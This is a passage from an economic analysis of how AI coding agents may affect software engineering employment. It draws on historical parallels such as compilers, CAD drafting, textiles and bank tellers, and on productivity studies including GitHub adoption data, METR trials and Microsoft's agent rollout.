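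Autor and Thompson found this pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They scored each task's difficulty by how rare and specialised the words in its description were, which is a rough measure, and their data end before coding agents existed. Steele and Cruz cite some early evidence from AI: Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job postings in 39 countries and found slightly higher wages after ChatGPT's release in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

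The effect of automating coding depends on whether it is an easy or an expert part of the job. For a developer who designs large systems, writing routine code is probably among the easier parts, so automating it should raise pay and make the job harder to enter. For a computer programmer who turns other people's designs into code, coding is the part that takes expertise, so automating it would leave work that more people could do, for less pay.

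This makes falling employment harder to interpret. If the number of developers fell while their pay rose, companies might still want as many as before but be unable to find enough qualified people. Autor and Thompson's model assumes this explanation by setting the elasticity of demand above 1. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could plausibly have fallen because higher productivity met all the demand for their work. They also find that occupations that lose tasks tend to shrink, whether those tasks are easy or hard.

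### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument that the tasks AI leaves to engineers will protect their jobs. In June 2026 they described software development as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the program, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer but left the other two largely unchanged, because both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers.

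A 2019 paper found that coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them on execution, and AI cuts those 40 to five. The project now takes 65 hours, so the company needs 54% more projects to keep all its engineers busy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for engineers to grow strongly, because they think that customers will buy much more software when it gets cheaper and that AI is a poor substitute for engineers.

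A month later Narayanan presented a version that was more favourable to employment. Fortune (2026) describes a slide from his talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, in which the sandwich had become a hamburger. With AI, the patty shrinks but the buns, which are deciding and delivering, grow. If they grew from 60 hours to 80 in the example above, the project would take 85 hours, and the company would need only 18% more projects. The extra hours can attract customers if they go into making a better product, but time spent finding an AI's mistakes mostly makes the product more expensive.

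*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into "accidental" ones, which come from the tools, and "essential" ones, which come from working out exactly what a complicated system should do. Brooks thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it". Clients usually don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it, so engineers have to find out by building and revising.

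Brooks also calculated that even a tool that eliminates all the accidental work can't make engineers ten times as productive unless that work takes up more than nine-tenths of their time. If execution takes 40% of their time, eliminating it makes them about 1.7 times as productive. If it takes 61%, they become about 2.6 times as productive.

Brooks underestimated how far automation could go. When he wrote, people had been predicting for almost 40 years that computers would write programs from a description of the problem, and he found it hard to imagine how this could work for ordinary software. Coding agents now do it routinely. Brooks also counted design as part of the essential difficulty of software, which he thought tools could not make much easier, but Narayanan and Kapoor put design in the layer of work that AI has already reduced.

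### Can AI decide and deliver too?

The programmer Simon Willison broadly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but Willison (2026) reports that AI also helps with deciding and verifying. He thinks engineers' lasting value is their deep understanding of the problem and of what the agents are building. In the bottleneck formula, halving the time a review takes has the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers. If AI did this, it could greatly increase output or greatly reduce the number of engineers needed for the same output.

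Demirer and colleagues think the bottleneck moves as the tools improve. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while newer agents can also assemble a finished set of changes and submit it for review. They think the gap between how much code is written and how much software is released may narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages.

AI may even take over steps that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and shows that it can be cheapest to give AI a whole run of them. For example, an agent might be good at finding a fault and testing a repair, while an engineer is slightly better at choosing the repair. Using the engineer means stopping the agent, reading what it has found, making the choice and starting it again. Letting the agent do all three steps and checking the result once may be cheaper.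 The paper finds that AI is indeed more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Engineers may therefore lose specification or review work even if they do it better than AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deciding and delivering resist automation in a way that "will not be overcome by capability improvements alone". They argue that as AI takes over simple decisions, every competitor can make those decisions equally well, so companies compete on harder ones that people still make. This assumes that people will always make some valuable decisions better than AI. Even if they do, those decisions may need fewer people, and those people may not be engineers.

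Their case for the delivery layer relies partly on today's AI being too unreliable for teams to release critical software without fully testing and understanding it. More reliable AI would weaken that case. But the last improvements in reliability may cost more than the human checking they replace, which could make partial automation the cheapest choice for a long time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that society can choose to keep people accountable through law, professional norms and policy, even if AI becomes reliable enough to work alone. Liability law already pushes companies in this direction. But a rule that someone must answer for a piece of software doesn't determine how many people a company needs. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator who controls a powerful machine, but one crane operator can lift what once took a large crew.

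## What happened to jobs when earlier tools raised productivity?

Programmers have been automating their own work since the 1950s. At first they had to write a separate instruction for every small operation, such as moving a number from one place in memory to another. A compiler is a program that lets them write something close to algebra or English instead, and translates each line into many machine instructions. IBM released FORTRAN, the first widely used compiled language, in 1957. Its designers had predicted in 1954 that it would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. COBOL, which followed in 1960, used English words for business programs, and some of its backers hoped that managers would be able to read programs and perhaps even write them.

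Brooks reported in 1986 that most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If the amount of software had stayed fixed, four in five programmers would have lost their jobs. Instead, the profession grew from almost nothing in 1950, when the US census had no category for programmers, to about 1.4 million full-time programmers and software developers by 2000.

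The prediction about non-specialists was partly right. Many scientists and engineers learned FORTRAN, and physicists still program enough for Crane and Soto to count them as coders. But demand for people who programmed for a living still grew.

Compilers were not the only cause of that growth. Computers became vastly cheaper over the same decades, which would have raised demand for programs even if writing them had stayed as slow as before. This history shows that jobs can grow rapidly despite a large gain in productivity, but not how strongly customers respond to cheaper programming alone.

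Bessen lists structured coding, automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software among the later advances in programming tools, and estimates that real software output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025. The number of developers also rose, because total software output grew faster than output per developer. Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50% gain from AI would not also add jobs.

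This argument is weakest if AI raises productivity quickly. At the 3.9% a year that Bessen estimates for 2003 to 2022, a 50% productivity gain takes more than ten years. If AI delivers it in two or three years, jobs could disappear before the new demand arrives.

### Programmers and developers since 2000

Developers account for all the growth in software jobs since 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) gives yearly numbers of computer programmers, and its *Employed full time* (2020) gives yearly numbers of software developers up to 2019. Both come from the household survey and cover only full-time employees.

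| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | 1,396,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 | 1,193,000 |
| 2010 | 429,000 | 973,000 | 1,402,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 | 2,139,000 |

The number of programmers fell by 38% between 2000 and 2019, while the number of developers rose by 142%. By 2025 there were 352,000 programmers, about half as many as in 2000.

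The timing of programmers' job losses doesn't fit very well with the idea that better tools eliminated the jobs of people who only wrote code and benefited those who designed software. Three quarters of the losses up to 2019 came in the first three years, when the dot-com bubble burst and technology companies cut back. Over the next 16 years, while tools kept improving, the number of programmers fell by only 14%. Still, programmers lost 29% of their jobs in those first three years, while developers lost less than 1%.

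Some programming work also went abroad. The careers publisher Vault gives outsourcing as one reason for the continuing decline, along with AI and computer users who can now write their own programs.

Part of the shift may be only a change in job titles. Crane and Soto checked job descriptions from a 2018 census survey. Nearly all the descriptions from people classed as programmers were plainly about programming, but so were about a third of those from people classed as developers. Many other developers wrote something like "develop software", which is too vague to show whether they mainly programmed. If a third of the 1.7 million developers in 2019 mainly wrote code, they outnumbered the people officially classed as programmers.

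Official counts of programmers also differ far more than those of developers. The household survey found 325,000 full-time programmers in 2024, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics, relying mainly on employers' reports, counted 121,200. Apparently, many people call themselves programmers when their employers call them something else. The split between the two occupations is therefore good evidence that employers have moved away from jobs defined as writing code to someone else's design, but it probably overstates how much coding work disappeared.

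### Computer-aided design and drafters

Physical engineering has a similar division of labour. Engineers and architects produce rough sketches and specifications, and drafters turn them into the detailed technical drawings that builders and manufacturers use. Drafters once drew by hand, so a late design change could mean redrawing several sheets. Computer-aided design (CAD) software made drawings much quicker to produce and correct. Chip designers went through a comparable change with their own design software.

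CAD made drafters more productive, but it also let other people do drafters' work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters*, engineers and architects now do many tasks that drafters used to do. Vault reports that some work has also moved the other way, with drafters increasingly doing jobs that traditionally belonged to engineers and architects.

An occupation can grow without any increase in demand for the product if it takes over work from a related occupation. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of engineering and 100 hours of drafting. CAD cuts the drafting to 30 hours, and the engineers do it themselves. The project now takes 130 hours, all of them worked by engineers. Total labour has fallen by 35%, but the company needs 30% more engineers for the same number of projects.

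The number of drafters has fallen much less than this example would suggest. Drafters held 199,800 jobs in 2012, according to official figures in Athens Tech's college catalogue page *Drafting Technology*, and 200,900 in 2019, according to a later edition of the catalogue. By 2025 they held 180,200. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a rise to 181,400 by 2035, with 5% more architectural and civil drafters, who do more of their work early in the design process, and 6% fewer mechanical drafters.

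These figures start about three decades after CAD began to spread, so they don't cover the period when firms first adopted it. They also can't show how many engineering jobs CAD created, because the number of engineers depends heavily on how much a country builds and manufactures.

Factory automation had a clearer effect on one technical occupation. Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal and other materials by following a program that someone has to write. Crane and Soto find that the number of people programming these tools has grown dramatically since the 1980s, although one would have expected no growth or a decline based on the industries that employ them. For the people who operate the machines, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects a 9% fall in employment between 2025 and 2035.

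With AI, engineers may take over work from testers, analysts and programmers, as they did from drafters. But they may also lose work to people outside the profession who build their own software with agents.

### Cotton, steel and cars

The longest record of productivity and jobs comes from manufacturing. During the nineteenth century, American cotton workers became nearly 30 times as productive, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If hours and the share of imports stayed the same, making that much cloth took more than three times as many workers. Steel and car making also added jobs for decades while productivity rose quickly, but all three industries later lost jobs. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in the part of the textile industry that Bessen examines, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel.

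Bessen explains both the rise and the fall in textile jobs by the saturation of demand. Early price cuts created many new uses for cloth, from a second set of clothes to curtains, but later cuts created few. By the mid-twentieth century, closets were full and industry already used textiles wherever they were helpful, so jobs disappeared as productivity kept rising.

Bessen estimated the price elasticity of demand near the start and end of each industry's record. The table also shows what each estimate implies for sales if the price falls by 10%.

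| Industry | Early elasticity | Effect of a 10% price cut | Late elasticity | Effect of a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +25% | 0.02 (1995) | +0.2% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +44% | 0.16 (1982) | +1.7% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +104% | 0.15 (2007) | +1.6% |

Rising incomes are another possible explanation, since richer people buy more cloth until they have enough. Bessen thinks prices mattered more. Between 1810 and 2011, average US income rose thirtyfold after inflation, while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold and the price of cloth fell by a factor of about a thousand. Growth in each industry also accelerated after a particular invention. The power loom reached US textile mills in 1814, American steelmakers adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913.

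The model fits the history closely, but its elasticities, which Bessen calls "very rough", were estimated using data from both the rise and the fall in employment. Someone in 1900 with only the first half of the record would have struggled to predict when cotton jobs would peak. Imports also contributed to the fall. Employment dropped below the model's predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, which Bessen attributes to globalization.

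The effect on software jobs depends largely on how much demand for software is still unmet, and nobody has a good way to measure that. Bessen thinks employment could fall if people stopped wanting new or improved software, but he sees no sign of that yet. Demand for software may also be harder to saturate than demand for cloth, because one program can create a need for others, and a bank with a thousand programs may still want one that does something new.

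But if demand for software has a saturation point, software may reach it sooner than cotton did. Productivity in cotton grew by about 3% a year between 1820 and 1900. A thirtyfold gain takes about 115 years at that rate, but about 58 years at the 6% a year that Bessen estimates for software since 2022. AI could shorten that further.

The model applies only while people still do some of the job. Bessen defends this assumption by following the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010. Only one, elevator operator, disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because another technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators).

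This record is reassuring, but an occupation can remain in the census long after most of its jobs have gone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still lists word processors and typists as an occupation, with 40,400 workers in 2025, and projects that employment will fall 34% over the following decade.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

People who expect AI to create jobs often cite bank tellers, whose numbers grew while banks installed cash machines that do much of the same work. The first US cash machine opened in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that between 1985 and 2002 the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. In 2011 Barack Obama cited cash machines as an example of technology that let businesses manage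 with fewer workers.

The usual explanation, from a 2015 article by Bessen, is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs* quotes the main figures: between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

The drop in tellers per branch slightly outweighs the growth in branches. When a branch goes from 20 tellers to 13, it has 65% as many as before, so banks would have had to open 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. With 43% more, they would employ about 7% fewer. This is consistent with the national total, which covers different years and includes rural branches, but the growth in urban branches does not quite explain why that total held up.

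Crane and Soto use bank tellers to test their method for separating changes in an occupation from changes in the industries that employ it. They calculate how many tellers there would have been if each industry had grown or shrunk as it did but kept the same share of tellers in its workforce. Any difference between that number and the actual number is a shock to the occupation itself. For example, if an industry with 100 tellers grows by 50%, it would have 150 tellers at the same share. If it still has 100, the occupation has lost 50 potential jobs.

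In census data from 1980 to 2012, the number of bank tellers was roughly flat, but it would have grown dramatically if it had kept pace with banking. Banks needed far fewer tellers for a given amount of banking, and growth in banking kept the total from falling. This is what we would expect if cash machines replaced tellers' work.

The method can't establish why banking grew. If cheaper branches caused the growth, cash machines indirectly created many of the jobs that offset the ones they removed. But regulatory changes also encouraged banks to open branches. If those changes were the main cause, tellers kept their jobs because the rules happened to change at the right time, and the example is weak evidence of how customers respond when technology lowers costs.

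The number of tellers eventually fell. There were 520,500 in 2014, and the government expected a fall of only about 8%, to about 480,000, by 2024, according to CUInsight, a news site for credit unions. By 2025 there were 339,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, 35% fewer than in 2014. The Bureau now projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Demand for new tellers has dropped even faster, with job postings down by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

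The main cause of the decline in teller jobs was online and mobile banking. Cash machines took over some of the work inside branches, but customers still had reasons to go there. Customers can now deposit checks and move money between accounts on their phones, which removes many of those reasons, so banks have been closing branches. Newer machines are also taking over more of the tellers' remaining tasks, such as issuing debit cards, and video links let one teller serve customers at several branches.

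Tellers became a popular example because the result was surprising, while many less surprising cases get little attention. Crane and Soto find large negative shocks to bookkeepers and telephone operators too. New work created by a technology can also be temporary. Employment of data entry keyers, who type information into computers, grew at first, perhaps because of computerization itself. From the 1990s the occupation shrank relative to the industries that employed it, possibly because of the internet and offshoring, and the Bureau expects a quarter of the remaining jobs to disappear by 2035.

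### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all these cases machines took over only part of the production process, so the number of jobs depended on how much more of the product people bought and who did the remaining work. Growth in an industry did not protect everyone in it. Employers wanted more software but employed fewer people with the title of programmer, and banking grew while each branch needed fewer tellers. AI could therefore increase the amount of engineering done while some engineers still lose their jobs.

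Textile employment grew for about a century before it fell, and teller employment stayed strong for decades after the first cash machine. Four years of rising developer employment since ChatGPT's release would fit the early part of either history.

Earlier programming tools are a limited guide to AI's effect on jobs because they did a much narrower job than AI can. A FORTRAN compiler translated a program that a person had already worked out in detail. It could not determine what the program was for, choose a better design or check whether the result met the customer's needs. Similarly, CAD software drew what the designer specified. People still had to do the work before and after the automated step, and that work grew as output rose.

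If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI mostly shrinks the middle layer of software work, the coding itself, then coding agents are like more powerful compilers, and the growth of programming since the 1950s is a useful guide. But agents can already propose a design, write the code, test it and review another agent's changes. No earlier tool did all of that, so these histories can't show what happens to employment when design, testing and review also become cheaper.

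## How much more do engineers produce with AI?

The more each engineer produces with AI, the more software output has to grow to keep every engineer employed. The most detailed evidence on this gain comes from Demirer and colleagues, who followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code.

GitHub records several stages of a developer's work. A developer saves a small set of changes as a commit, then submits commits in a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the main version of the program. Someone reviews the pull request and merges it if it is acceptable. Each project has its own repository, and its developers periodically package the code as a numbered release for users.

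Demirer and colleagues compared three generations of tools: the 2022 autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot; interactive agents that a developer supervises, such as Claude Code; and autonomous agents that work alone and return a finished pull request, as Codex can. They matched each adopter with a similar developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Requiring a pull request on that date matters because people often try new tools when they are busy, and the one-year gap matters because someone who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately.

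The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | +148% |
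| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

In round numbers, autocomplete raised commits by 40%, adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But all three together raised the number of projects by about 50% and releases by only 30%. Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so the 30% includes nothing from them.

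The sums are less reliable than the separate estimates because they add effects on different people in different years. The averages also count a developer who makes one commit a week as much as one who makes a hundred, which overstates the effect on total output because the least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active 25% of developers and by 62% among the most active 25%, who had been making about 75% of all commits. Weighting each group by its earlier commits reduces the average gain from 109% to roughly 70%.

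Releases are the closest of these measures to what an employer sells, but the estimate for them is the least certain. It leaves out most developers because they had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, while the estimated changes for users of Copilot's interactive agent and of Codex were close to zero. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much new software each one contains.

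The study did not assign the tools at random, so some of the gain may come from developers adopting them just as they became more active. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. Commits rose by 23% in the long run after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, but a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Bias of that size could explain much of the autocomplete result but not the much larger gain from agents. A more serious limit is that the study covers public repositories, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use or sell without publishing the code.

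### How the gain shrinks between code and release

A bottleneck would make the gain shrink in this way. Demirer and colleagues fitted the bottleneck formula to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They assumed that each stage combines the previous stage's output with a fixed amount of human effort. A weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 best reproduced the decline. An elasticity that low means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

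With these values, the model predicts that 228% more lines of code would lead to 54% more files (51% measured), 30% more commits (36% measured), 19% more pull requests (11% measured), 13% more projects (14% measured) and 9% more releases (10% measured). Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, agents must also have helped with some of the work that comes after writing code.

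Demirer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They fitted two numbers to five results, assuming that both numbers stay the same at every stage and that developers cannot move time from coding to review.

### More apps, but no more use of them

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether more finished software was reaching the public. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the monthly number fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Only SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no clear increase.

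The extra apps attracted hardly any extra users. For the three stores with usage data, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed flat on Apple's and Google's stores and fell on Chrome's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Either many of the new apps are not very good, or people have limited time to find and try them, and we can't tell which from the study. Three months may also be too short for people to discover a useful but obscure app. But if output means software that somebody uses or pays for, doubling the number of new apps without increasing use adds very little output.

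### What the randomised trials found

In a randomised trial, AI access is assigned by chance, either to people or to tasks, so the comparison doesn't depend on who chose to adopt it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes a small early trial in which GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished the two-hour task 55% faster, and the review says this became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

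Cui and colleagues then ran trials on ordinary work, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks on average. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers got most of the benefit, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports smaller increases in weekly pull requests, of 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture. These trials tested autocomplete, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

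In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial that found the opposite. The study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) adds that these developers accepted only 44% of the code the AI generated and spent 9% of their time waiting for it.

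That slowdown no longer applies to current tools. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. That is equivalent to completing about 22% and 4% more tasks in the same number of hours. Both estimates are highly uncertain, with ranges that run from a clear speedup to tasks taking 9% longer.

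METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

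Controlled studies of 2026 agents are still scarce, and developers who will work without agents are getting harder to find as agents become more useful. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. If that also happens in long projects, developers will later spend some of the time they saved writing code on working out what it does.

### Agents inside a large company

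The best evidence on agents in commercial work comes from Microsoft, which let its engineers use Claude Code and a similar Copilot tool in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that the first adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the tools, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The comparison is based on the records of engineers who never used either tool. The same test on a date three months before the rollout showed almost no effect, as expected.

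These engineers already had Copilot's older features, including an agent inside their code editor, so the 24% gain is on top of any gain from those. It lasted all four months of the study. However, the adopters chose to start early and may have been the people with the most to gain. The authors also work for a company that sells AI coding tools.

Engineers merged about 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used AI agents on five or more days than in weeks when they did not use them. This difference may overstate the gain from full-time use, because a week full of small, easy changes could increase both the use of agents and the number of pull requests.

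Better models may not raise output much in the short run. In June 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 model for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment. Most of the 297 developers in the study switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a common coding test. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned. The share merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, which could be due to chance.

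That share had little room to rise, because these developers were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. Hua also looked at other model upgrades in 2026. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with a range from 5% fewer to 10% more. That range rules out a large immediate jump in the number of finished changes, but a better model might let developers make harder changes in each pull request.

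Demirer and colleagues did find that commits by early users of Claude Code increased sharply after the Opus 4.5 model came out in November 2025. They followed developers for months, while Hua compared the week before each model upgrade with the week after. People may need longer than a week to find out what a new model can do. Commits also come early in the development process, where Demirer and colleagues find the largest gains.

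### Why more code means less than it seems

Lines of code are the easiest measure of output to count, but also the most misleading. By Demirer and colleagues' figures, the tools together multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3. Some of the difference comes from padded code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that developers in METR's first trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not.

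Extra code also inflates the share of code written by AI. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day and an agent adds 300 more, AI's share is 75%, even though it has taken over none of the engineer's previous work.

Kwa tried to work out what a rise in code means for total output. Anthropic had reported that each of its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing else. In a standard economic model with an elasticity of substitution of 1, output then rises by a factor of

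8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code and because some of the extra code is barely useful. If AI also makes code 1.8 times as long for the same functionality, the result is closer to 2. This is one researcher's opinion, and others at METR dispute it. It also concerns a company that builds the tools and employs people who are unusually good at using them.

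The calculation also conflicts with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated. Kwa argues that the elasticity at Anthropic must be at least 0.5. With a lower elasticity, an eightfold increase in code would mean that AI made coding more than 23 times as fast and that researchers spent less than 17% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. The argument depends on researchers producing code only when it is worth their time. If they also produce it because it is easy or fun, the eightfold increase is weaker evidence about the elasticity, and bottlenecks could be as tight as Demirer and colleagues think.

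Engineers' own estimates are also high. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. At the median, they thought AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might take an hour instead of a week to build an interactive chart that adds little value. Even the estimates of value may be too high, since developers in METR's first trial overestimated their gain by about 40 percentage points.

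Estimates of time saved should therefore be treated as upper limits. METR (2026) estimated that seven of its staff worked 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they did with Claude Code, but expected their true productivity gain to be substantially lower. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. On 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, they merged work that AI models estimated would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Without AI, however, the engineers would probably have chosen a simpler way to do the work or left some of it undone.

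### Review, discarded code and defects

Checking AI-written code takes time even when the code is good. A study of autocomplete cited by Robbes and colleagues found that developers spent 22% of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14% writing new code. With agents, developers check the finished pull request instead, where Chen and Stratton found the bottleneck.

Many developers on public projects avoid this burden by skipping outside review. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request took less than half an hour from opening to merging. A bank or a hospital could not work like this, so results from public projects may overstate what AI adds where review is required.

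Some of the code never gets used. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests by agents in popular Python projects. Developers rejected 2,135 of them, or 23%. The rate varied widely by agent, from 10% for Codex to 62% for Devin. The data was collected in November 2025, so newer agents may do better. A reviewer loses little time on a rejected pull request that can be dismissed at a glance, but much more if it takes an hour to find out what is wrong.

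Studies disagree about whether agents' merged code is worse than human code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 public projects for about a year. Developers changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human ones, but changed them to fix faults at a 46% higher rate. Agents' code also introduced more security weaknesses. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, and found that the agents' pull requests were no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to introduce bugs.

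The difference may come from the work agents did. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly gave them repetitive, clearly defined tasks, which are easier to get right. Review also seems to matter. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance, relative to human code, for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's changes merged without review. This suggests that skipping review postpones some of the work instead of saving it, though careless projects may also have more faults for other reasons.

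The extra corrections can cancel a large part of a moderate gain. Suppose a piece of software takes 80 hours to build and 20 hours to fix later. If AI cuts the building time to 60 hours and the fixing time stays the same, output per engineer rises by 25%. If fixing instead takes 46% longer, the total is 89 hours and the gain is only 12%. This assumes that people make all the corrections at their old speed, which is pessimistic because agents can fix faults too.

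Xia and Miller cite a study of 807 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Work sped up at first, but the code became more complex, which later slowed the projects down. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not see the gains fade at Microsoft, and they think newer tools may be part of the reason. Their data cover four months, which is long enough to rule out a quick fade but not a slow build-up of hard-to-maintain code.

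Companies can also move people to the stages where work piles up. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's suggestion to make teams smaller and put more effort into merging, releasing and maintaining software. Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer engineers, because a company can retrain developers or hire people for those stages, or run more teams on more projects.

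### How large is the gain?

Evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that professional engineers who regularly use AI agents produce roughly 10% to 50% more, and most plausibly 20% to 30% more. Microsoft's 24% and the 30% rise in releases both fall within the narrower range, although they measure different things. METR's second trial found gains of 4% and 22%, both of which are probably too low. The 50% rise in projects and the lower end of engineers' own estimates of value support a gain near 50%. The gain could be as low as 10%, mainly because some of the extra software needs correcting or goes unused.

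Output at the leading AI companies may have doubled or more, as Kwa estimates, but their engineers aren't typical. The average gain across all engineers is also lower than the average among those who use AI. If half of engineers use agents and gain 25%, the average gain across the profession is 12.5%. Robbes and colleagues found signs of coding agents in an estimated 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026, and adoption was growing quickly.

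Companies could produce the same output with 9% fewer engineers after a 10% productivity gain, 20% fewer after a 25% gain and a third fewer after a 50% gain. At Kwa's factor of 2.5, they would need 60% fewer. Most of these measurements end in the spring of 2026 and agents have improved since, so the gain at the end of 2026 is probably higher. How much higher depends mainly on whether agents have also made review and release faster.

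## Is demand for software growing, and who gets the extra work?

If AI makes engineers 25% more productive, software output has to grow by 25% for all of them to keep their jobs. US businesses' investment in software grew by 27% between 2022 and 2025 after adjusting for prices, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index* (2026). Bessen's figure for output growth, about 9.3% a year, probably comes from this series, which grew at that rate between 2003 and 2025.

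The table splits the period at 2022, as Bessen does for productivity. Prices come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). The last row is output divided by output per developer.

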